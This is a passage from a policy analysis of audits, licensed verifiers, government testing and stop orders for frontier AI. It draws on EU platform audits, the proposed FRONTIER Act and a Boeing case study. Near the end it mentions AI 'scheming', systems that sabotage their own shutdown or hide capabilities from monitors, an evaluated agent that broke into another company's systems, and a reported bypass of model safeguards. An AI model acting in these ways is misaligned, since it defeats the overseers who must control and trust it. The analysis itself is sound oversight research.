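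The reports that employers did publish also have limits. Gerchick et al. (2025) gathered all 44 they could find as of early November 2024. They note that researchers, journalists and even some of the auditors argue that these audits do not fully evaluate the hiring tools.

Illinois should largely avoid the problem of missing audits. Its law applies to a handful of companies and defines them by computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than a definition of hiring software. From 2027, large developers must also register with the state, which will publish a list of them. An official could spend an afternoon comparing that list with the published audits to find any that are missing.

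However, the comptroller's figures suggest that officials could miss problems when they read the audit reports. The city's staff looked at 32 companies and missed most of what a more careful team found. In Illinois, staff at the Attorney General's office and the emergency management agency will read redacted copies of the reports, and they will need to understand frontier AI well enough to spot what an auditor left out.

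### Audits of the largest platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer comparison because it covers large technology companies and requires them to manage risks that are hard to define. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The first 19 services published their audit reports in late 2024, and a third round is now coming out. The big accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, so Europe has already tried the sort of auditor that Didech had in mind.

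These auditors do report failures. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts overall negative opinions for 19 of the 23 services in the 2025 round. Services most often failed a fairly concrete duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Forty-three percent of the reports were negative on that duty. KPMG is TikTok's auditor and has an interest in the system appearing to work well, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

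The auditors examined the vaguer duties much less thoroughly. The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to public health or civic debate, and this requirement is the part of the law that most resembles a frontier safety framework. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the paperwork existed and was consistent.

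For instance, platforms must assess risks before launching a feature that could have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors advised their clients to write a clearer policy on when to do this. None of the three said that a particular feature had launched without a required assessment. Saying so would have required them to judge the feature itself.

In some cases, auditors agreed in advance not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found such an agreement in a contract between EY and Meta, Facebook's owner. EY's report on Facebook mostly repeated the legal text and, where Meta had defined a vague term, "management's definition" of it. For example, Meta had defined handling complaints in a "timely" way as handling them within 72 hours. EY also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's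 algorithms, although those are central to the risks the law addresses.

Auditors under the EU's rules are supposed to analyse whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as Holznagel points out, but most still kept to procedure. Audits under Illinois's SB 315 cover only whether the company complied with its own rules, so accounting firms that avoid judging safeguards in the EU are unlikely to start doing so in Illinois.

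Auditors can also reach the same verdict in different ways. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms let influencers label paid posts. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to interpret the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

### What the auditors declined to judge

The biggest gaps in the audits were in areas that the European Commission was already investigating. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to leave out these provisions.

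Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that KPMG again declined this year to assess parts of TikTok's compliance, including its protection of minors. Deloitte left out seven risks at the shopping site Shein.

The same could happen in Illinois. SB 315 requires the auditor to report whether the company complied and makes no exception for matters under investigation, but the DSA has no such exception either. If the FTC or a state attorney general were investigating a developer in 2028, a cautious auditor might say nothing about the conduct in question.

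FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in the first round, gave negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating them. Among other things, it found that X had treated its policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people, instead of removing them, purely as a safeguard and had not assessed the risks the policy might create.

Under the DSA, a company whose audit report is not fully positive has a month to say how it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). X refused FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group that advises auditors not to judge matters under investigation. BDO withheld its conclusions on those matters.

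A change of auditor does not always have this result. AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, was the only other company to switch auditors between the first two rounds, from KPMG to FTI. This year FTI concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough. FTI also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

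KPMG found that negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round of audits to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Some of this improvement probably reflects better compliance, since an audit gives a company a list of things to fix. But the figures would also improve if companies switched from critical auditors to more lenient ones. X went from several negative opinions to none on any individual duty, without adopting FTI's advice on systemic risk.

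The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, based on its own investigation. Illinois has no comparable body with specialised staff who investigate the same companies as the auditors, so more will depend on what its auditors are willing to write.

The non-binding guidelines on protecting children online that the European Commission published in July 2025 seem promising. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicted that they would influence this year's audits, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their own procedures against them. An auditor who has an official description of good practice has less need to rely on management's definition. SB 315 does not assign any Illinois agency to write such a description for frontier AI, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give that job to the Commerce Department.

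### Larkfield's auditor arrives

Suppose the Illinois audit requirement is in force when Larkfield gets its borderline hacking result. The launch is in three weeks and the auditor is due in seven months. Larkfield decides the model is below its threshold, launches on time and leaves out the stronger safeguards.

The auditor reads the test results at Larkfield's offices and confirms that the staff ran the test the framework describes and that the right committee approved the release. The framework has no rule for borderline results, so the auditor has no basis for faulting Larkfield's decision. It reports substantial compliance and may recommend a clearer policy on ambiguous results, much as auditors in Europe have done.

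If the framework had required Larkfield to treat any doubtful result as crossing the threshold, the auditor would have a material deviation to report. That assumes the hacking rule counts as part of the framework that Illinois law covers. Larkfield's lawyers would say it doesn't, because helping a human hacker is probably not a catastrophic risk under the act. An auditor that avoids legal questions might accept that argument.

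The auditor might also find the email in which an evaluator said the model was over the threshold. Illinois guarantees the auditor access to materials, so it could request the relevant messages if it knew to look for them. The FRONTIER Act would also let the auditor interview the evaluator.

If the auditor reported a deviation, Larkfield would have 30 days to publish the report and could redact the test score on security grounds. The Attorney General would receive the same version and could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. By then the model would have been on sale for most of a year. Larkfield could also choose a different auditor for the next audit.

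## Licensed verifiers who judge whether the safeguards are good enough

A weak framework can pass a compliance audit, so the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would also make the biggest developers hire a licensed private body, called an independent verification organization (IVO), to judge the framework itself. Congress has not passed the bill, so most of the evidence on how IVOs would behave comes from other industries.

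### From California to Congress

In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set safety goals, license private regulators to pursue them, and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

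The nonprofit Fathom backed a version of the idea in California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. In its early form, the bill let developers choose whether to seek certification from a state-approved private body. A certified developer would have a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage its model had caused. Critics saw this as a liability shield that a company could buy from an assessor it chose.

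Virginia has been more cautious. A new law there only directs state officials to study whether such a scheme is feasible, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The idea reached Congress on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its safety duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it also covered many other areas, including workforce training and cybersecurity (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The draft already included licensed verifiers. They would have audited models after training,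 and no federal agency could have vetoed a release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The sponsors split up the draft, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but said it had flaws to fix.

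The new bill replaced the draft's single revenue threshold with tiers that also depend on AI spending. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months, need a verifier. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the focus on AI spending as a way to spare smaller innovators. But a company must meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent $30 billion on a model and had almost no revenue would not need a verifier. This is strange because the bill covers the risks of models that companies use only in-house.

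The bill has moved slowly since. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, new language on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November instead.

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the revision would let stricter state laws stand and that the full text had still not been released. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead alone. Broadband Breakfast also reported that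 Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

None of the reported changes affects how a verifier gets its licence or what standard it applies, so the July text is still the best guide to both. The bill, like the VET AI Act, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Getting and losing a licence

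The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Under section 3 of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a would-be verifier submits a plan that sets out:

- the tests, measures and methods it would use
- how it would recommend fixes and check whether the developer had made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date
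- who would do the work, including any subcontractors, and what qualifies them

The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses meet the bill's safety standard. No applicant could meet a literal reading of "ensure", because a verifier can recommend safeguards but cannot make a developer install them, so the Under Secretary would presumably read the word loosely.

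Verifiers' independence is harder to ensure. A verifier would have to report its funding and audit its own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill leaves the remaining conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. The compliance-audit clause bans financial interests and fees that depend on the findings, but Section 5, which covers verifiers, does not. The regulations would probably add these bans, but Congress could make sure of it by copying two sentences into Section 5.

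Even with those bans, the developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. Probably fewer than a dozen companies would reach the upper tier, so a verifier could earn most of its income from one or two AI companies while having to prove its independence from the AI industry.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier's plan was misleading, if the verifier departs significantly from that plan, loses its independence or breaks its other duties under section 5, or if technology makes its methods obsolete. The verifier also loses its licence if models it has verified fail to meet the safety standard, unless it spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make.

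The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. Developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting on the day the Under Secretary licensed one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin. If only one body qualified, every very large developer might have to use it, and there would be no competition among verifiers.

### What the verifier may see

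A verifier has better access than a compliance auditor. The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The developer may impose security rules, but only ones "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The audit clause, by contrast, expressly lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying. If the developer limits the verifier's access in any way that matters, the verifier must describe the limit in its report.

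Verification also covers models that the developer uses only internally, which matters now that the leading companies' strongest models are unreleased. A verifier may bring in specialists, such as a laboratory that knows about pathogens, but remains responsible for their work.

Access to staff helps verifiers only if the staff are willing to talk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An engineer who answered a verifier's questions frankly would have to rely on other laws for protection.

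### Benefits against catastrophe

The verifier's central task is to decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

In the simplest case, there is one possible catastrophe, which would cost H dollars and has probability p. Its expected cost is p × H, and the safeguards are adequate when that is less than the expected benefits, B. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and could contribute to an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected cost equals the expected benefits when the probability of the attack is 4%. Two verifiers could read the same test results and estimate different probabilities. One who estimates 1% calculates an expected cost of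 $5 billion and approves the safeguards, while one who estimates 5% calculates $25 billion and finds them inadequate.

Nobody can say with confidence which of them is right. The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks, but it has trials in which researchers counted how many patients got better and how many fell ill. There is not yet a record of $500 billion AI disasters from which to calculate a rate, and a hacking test measures what a model can do, which is only one factor in how likely someone is to use it to cause a catastrophe.

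The benefits are about as hard to estimate. The developer knows the most about them but has a strong incentive to overestimate them. The bill also does not specify whether to count everything users gain from the model or only what they gain over the best alternative model. If three rivals sell similar models, the second figure could be a small fraction of the first.

A deeper problem with comparing totals is that a developer can pass without adopting a safeguard worth far more than it costs. In the example above, a developer whose model has a 1% chance of contributing to the attack passes with $15 billion to spare. It would pass even if a $10 million safeguard could halve the risk and so avoid $2.5 billion of expected damage. A court in a negligence case would probably ask why the company had not bought the safeguard. The verifier may recommend it, but the definition does not require it.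 Since larger benefits can offset a larger risk, the definition could also allow the most popular models to be the most dangerous.

Aviation instead sets a fixed limit on risk. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance treats as roughly one in a billion per flight hour, however profitable the aircraft is. AI testers could not measure a chance that small, but with a fixed limit they would at least not have to argue about the benefits.

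Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard while leaving verifiers free to improve their methods. That freedom makes sense while the science is new, but as the example shows, two verifiers can apply the same standard and reach opposite answers. The Under Secretary could reduce such disagreements through the regulations the bill calls for on minimum requirements for assessments. The regulations could specify, for example, how to count benefits and how to report a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate.

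The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. Giving the same model to two verifiers who cannot see each other's work would be a cheap way to test how repeatable their judgements are. If they often disagreed, one verifier's approval would be weak evidence that a model's safeguards are good enough.

### Thirty days at Larkfield

Under the federal bill, Larkfield must have a verifier, whose review should cover the borderline hacking result. Suppose the verifier reruns the hacking test and interviews the evaluators, including the one who wrote in an email that the model was over the threshold. It finishes its report three weeks before launch and recommends the stronger safeguards.

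| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to Larkfield and to the Under Secretary at the same time. |
| 14 | Larkfield must have told the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations. |
| 21 | The verifier must have given a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. This is also launch day. |
| 30 | Larkfield must have filed its response with the Under Secretary, including the verifier's opinion, and published a summary and a redacted copy of the report. |
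| About six months | The next report is due, unless the verifier decides to report sooner. |

If everyone uses all the time the bill allows, the verifier's final opinion arrives on the day the model goes on sale. Hospitals and other likely targets may not learn of the problem until nine days later. The government has the report from the first day, but the bill does not require it to reply.

This timetable is also generous to the verifier, since no rule ties its reports to a launch. A verifier that reported in March could wait until September to report again, even if Larkfield released a model in June. Supplemental reports partly remedy this. The verifier must send one within seven days if new information, new capabilities or a material change to a model invalidates an earlier favourable finding. Larkfield would then have seven days to reply, and the verifier another seven to give its opinion.

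A third deadline applies if the verifier decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. A borderline hacking score would probably not meet that test, because "imminent" means a present or impending risk.

### After an adverse opinion

Suppose that on day 14 Larkfield writes, "We have read the recommendations and intend to take no action." On day 21 the verifier calls this response inadequate, but Larkfield launches anyway. Larkfield has almost certainly complied with section 5. The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day do not apply to rejecting the verifier's recommendations.

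The Under Secretary might still claim that two phrases in the bill allow a regulation forcing developers to make the fixes. Section 5 refers to "corrective action obligations" without imposing any on the developer, and Section 3 tells the Under Secretary to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". A developer could answer that the second phrase appears in a list of rules for verifiers, and that only verifiers have a licence to lose. The sponsors seem to favour the developer's reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow" and does not mention compulsory fixes. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so the Under Secretary could easily lose.

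Larkfield would be in more trouble if it promised to install the safeguards and then did not, because a material misrepresentation in its filing to the government carries a fine. If the filing later became inaccurate, the verifier would also have to report that within seven days. A company that wants to stay flexible will therefore promise little, much as companies did in their voluntary pledges.

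Ignoring the verifier could still be expensive, because a hacking victim's lawyers could show a jury the verifier's signed warning. Unlike the early version of SB 813, the bill gives the developer no immunity from such a suit. Business customers and insurers would also read the published summary. These pressures would probably lead most companies to follow the verifier's advice most of the time. They would be weakest when a company feared falling behind a rival more than a lawsuit, which is also when the advice matters most.

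Fathom's request for earlier government powers addresses cases like this. One modest version would let the Under Secretary order a specific fix when a second verifier agreed that the safeguards were inadequate. The developer could release the model after making the fix, so this power would be narrower than requiring government approval for every launch.

### Would competing verifiers be strict?

In Fathom's announcement, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He prefers "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier that invented a better test could win clients and force others to catch up, while a government agency might keep using the old test for years. Government testing offices also struggle to offer salaries close to those at AI companies, while private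 firms can come closer.

That works well when buyers want quality. A restaurant that serves bad food loses customers because they eat the food themselves. But a developer that hires a lenient verifier gets approved more easily, while other people bear most of the risk.

Credit ratings show what can go wrong when evaluators are paid by the companies they evaluate. Companies pay agencies to rate their bonds, and investors rely on the ratings. The official commission on the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and eventually downgraded 83% of them. More competition does not seem to have helped. In a 2011 study, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies issued more generous ratings that predicted defaults less well.

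The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, points to a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned each factory an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is unclear whether assigning auditors would be enough on its own. The FRONTIER Act allows repeat assessments but lets developers choose their verifiers.

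The bill relies instead on the threat of revocation. When a model turns out to be unsafe, the verifier keeps its licence if it had already warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. It therefore has a reason to report every weakness it finds, and perhaps some that hardly matter. The Under Secretary does not have to wait for a disaster to revoke a licence, since a second assessment that found the safeguards inadequate could be grounds on its own.

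The threat works only if somebody is willing to carry it out. If there are only two or three verifiers, losing one could leave a developer with nobody to hire, so the Under Secretary would be reluctant to remove one. Regulators faced a similar problem with the large credit rating agencies, which kept their official status after the 2008 financial crisis. In Europe, X replaced an auditor that had criticised it, and did so long before any regulator had to consider whether the auditor was too lenient or too strict.

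The threat of lawsuits would do little to make verifiers careful. If a model causes a catastrophe, the verifier is immune from claims over the losses, even if its work was careless. The one exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue the verifier. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products in a public health emergency. Legally, a verifier that followed the regulations has not committed wilful misconduct.

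Some protection is reasonable, because liability for one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier, and few firms would enter the business on those terms. Fear of liability may also have made European auditors reluctant to judge the largest online platforms. But the immunity covers only losses that result from a catastrophe, so a developer that lost sales because a verifier was too strict could apparently still sue. The verifier would then face greater legal risk from a harsh report than from a lenient one, unless its contract provided otherwise. Congress could correct this by protecting any honest opinion while leaving verifiers liable for gross carelessness up to a fixed amount.

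The bill forbids verifiers from misrepresenting their findings, but its fines apply only to developers. The main penalty for verifiers is again losing their licence, although lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for verifiers. It would count them, assess their capacity and independence, and recommend changes. Its reports could reveal that the market has only one supplier or that a verifier depends on one client. But the first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might be no completed assessments to examine. The bill also does not require the office to check whether the verifiers' judgements were right. Congress could judge leniency better from a table showing how often each verifier found safeguards inadequate, and how often a second one disagreed,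 than from a count of licences.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, wants to go further, arguing that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time of their decisions. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep each report and its supporting material for five years. But it does not clearly require a developer that overrules its own evaluator to record its reasons that day. Without that record, a verifier who arrived months later would have to rely on memories and stray emails.

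### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation has relied on delegated safety checks for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises people inside the manufacturer to approve some designs on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has had a unit of such employees. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's rules as the FAA would.

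Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software called MCAS acted on a reading from one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. Boeing had not kept its safety documents up to date with the changes or explained the system as a whole. The panel also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured the employees who acted for the FAA.

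The House Transportation Committee's investigation, which ended in September 2020, found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. A whistleblower also gave the committee an internal survey from 2016, in which 39% of responding Boeing employees with delegated authority reported undue pressure.

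An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation drew a milder lesson. It concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and had helped make American aviation very safe. This was a reasonable view, since fatal airline accidents had become extremely rare over the many years in which manufacturers used delegation. The 737 MAX shows that delegation can fail badly, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

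A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, because it would not work for the developer or depend on it for promotion. It would also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, whereas Boeing's managers had many chances to influence a finding before the FAA heard of it.

It would be harder to prevent a developer from withholding information. The verifier gets access "upon request", so it has to know what to ask for. If Larkfield made its model more capable after the hacking test, much as Boeing strengthened its software, the verifier might keep relying on the old result. After the crashes, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems without being asked. The FRONTIER Act could likewise require developers to report any change that might alter an earlier finding.

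The Boeing case also shows that private checking depends heavily on the government office that supervises it. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people, with the power to refuse approval, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees. The new Under Secretary would oversee far fewer verifiers, but would need staff who could tell a good assessment from a bad one. The bill charges developers fees to pay for a public register of their names and owners, but it includes no such fee for supervising verifiers. Congress would have to fund that supervision, and it appropriated only $10 million for the government's existing AI testing office.

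## Government testing, approval and prohibition

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can reject its verifier's advice and release a model unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes. Some members of Congress, and lately the chief executive of Anthropic, want the government to do more itself. It could test every frontier model and report the results, withhold approval until a model passes, or stop or ban a model whether or not anyone has tested it. CAISI already tests models that companies choose to submit, so the dispute is mostly about whether the government should be able to compel companies.

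### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a programme for testing AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a system, whatever its size, would have to take part from the time it took steps to start a training run.

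On request, a developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training. The FRONTIER Act gives a verifier access to a company's records, staff and systems, whereas under this bill the government could demand the model itself. The department guards nuclear weapons secrets, so it is better prepared than most to hold this material. But a second copy of the weights is another copy that thieves could target, and the bill has no rules on how to store it.

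The programme would offer classified testing by teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, to measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, these incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. They also include significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Testers can try to provoke deception in a laboratory, but laboratory tests would reveal little about a model's effect on wages.

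The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without taking part in the evaluation and giving the department what it asked for. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, whereas most other bills set a maximum fine. The bill doesn't require a system to pass the evaluation, so a developer that cooperated fully could deploy its system immediately after receiving a highly critical report.

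The bill also leaves unclear whether a developer counts as having participated when it submits a model or only when the department finishes testing it. Under the second interpretation, a slow programme could delay a release for months without finding anything wrong. The prohibition covers only systems that leave the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a model internally while it waited.

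*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Hawley, 2025) presents the bill as a transparency measure, but *Review* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025) calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. That seems right, because the bill would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, covering standards, certification, licensing, and monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

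The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the department took its full 90 days to get started, it would have only about nine months of testing to draw on for its first plan. It might have much less, because the blog points out that the bill provides no new money.

### Approval before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, wants mandatory government review. When President Trump signed the voluntary testing order in June 2026, his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) said the order "lacks real teeth". Gottheimer argued that before releasing models with dangerous capabilities, developers must share them with the government and operators of critical infrastructure. Even a good private audit would not meet that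 demand, because reading an auditor's summary would not let a power company try the model on its own systems.

Having to share a model is a weaker requirement than having to get permission to release it. A permission system needs a standard for passing, a deadline for the agency, and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a government licence for every frontier model, based on audits by approved private auditors. If the government did not object within a set time after a company submitted its audit, the model would count as approved.

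The proposal borrows this rule from American merger law. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials must act if they want to stop the deal. The rule prevents indefinite delays, but it also means that an understaffed agency approves models by doing nothing. By contrast, a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so a shortage of reviewers delays good drugs instead of letting bad ones through.

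### China's filing system

China has had an approval system for generative AI since August 2023. It applies to services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes most chatbots. A company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials call this a filing, but in practice a company can't launch a service until the regulator accepts it.

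The national standard that regulators adopted in 2024 has numerical pass marks. It lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. On a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything. The company runs these tests first, and officials can then run their own. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

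A government can therefore put hundreds of AI services through a compulsory check, but China's check is mainly about speech. The first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", and a question bank is much better at testing for such content than for hacking risks. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, although its maker, Moonshot AI, works under this system. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use.

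Companies have also complained about the process. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had initially failed for reasons the company could not work out, and that passing took months.

### Orders to stop a model

Two American bills would let the government stop a model without setting up an approval system. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before a disaster if the risk is imminent, while Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after something has gone wrong.

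| Point | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| What an order can reach | Development, release and internal use | AI systems that a company offers to others |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final, renewable on a fresh finding | No limit in the bill |
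| First appeal | An expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order | A petition within 48 hours, which the Secretary must decide within five days |
| Court | Federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Highest fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day, and prosecution if wilful | $20 million a day |

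According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow this. A final order would require a written finding. Every order would have to state its basis and what the company must do to get it lifted, and Congress would receive a copy. Together, the two kinds of order could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary would need to make a new finding.

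The Secretary also carries the burden of proof. Under section 8 the government has to show that a model is dangerous, whereas in an approval system a company has to wait until it can show that its model is safe. AI evaluations usually produce uncertain evidence, so whoever carries the burden will often lose, and section 8 will probably catch only flagrant cases.

The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would first require operators to keep the technical means to halt a system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. In the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, a supporter says no law now guarantees that companies can take these steps.

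A covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. It also includes cases where a system sabotages its own shutdown, hides its capabilities from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. None of the last three requires harm, so the bill sets a far lower bar than section 8 for responding to an incident. Homeland Security could then order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown, in proportion to the incident. An appeal would not suspend the order, and the company's petition would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer it within five days.

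Yet the bill might not cover the incident that helped build support for it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations, with a model OpenAI had not released, and that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". The government could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's systems has left that environment. The lack of a release is a harder problem, because an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before early January, and Congress could still close this gap with a short amendment.

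### Stopping models without a statute

In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two models taken offline without authority from either bill. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, while limiting Mythos 5, the underlying model, to vetted organisations. Masnick (2026) reports on the website Techdirt that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told the government about a way around the safeguards.

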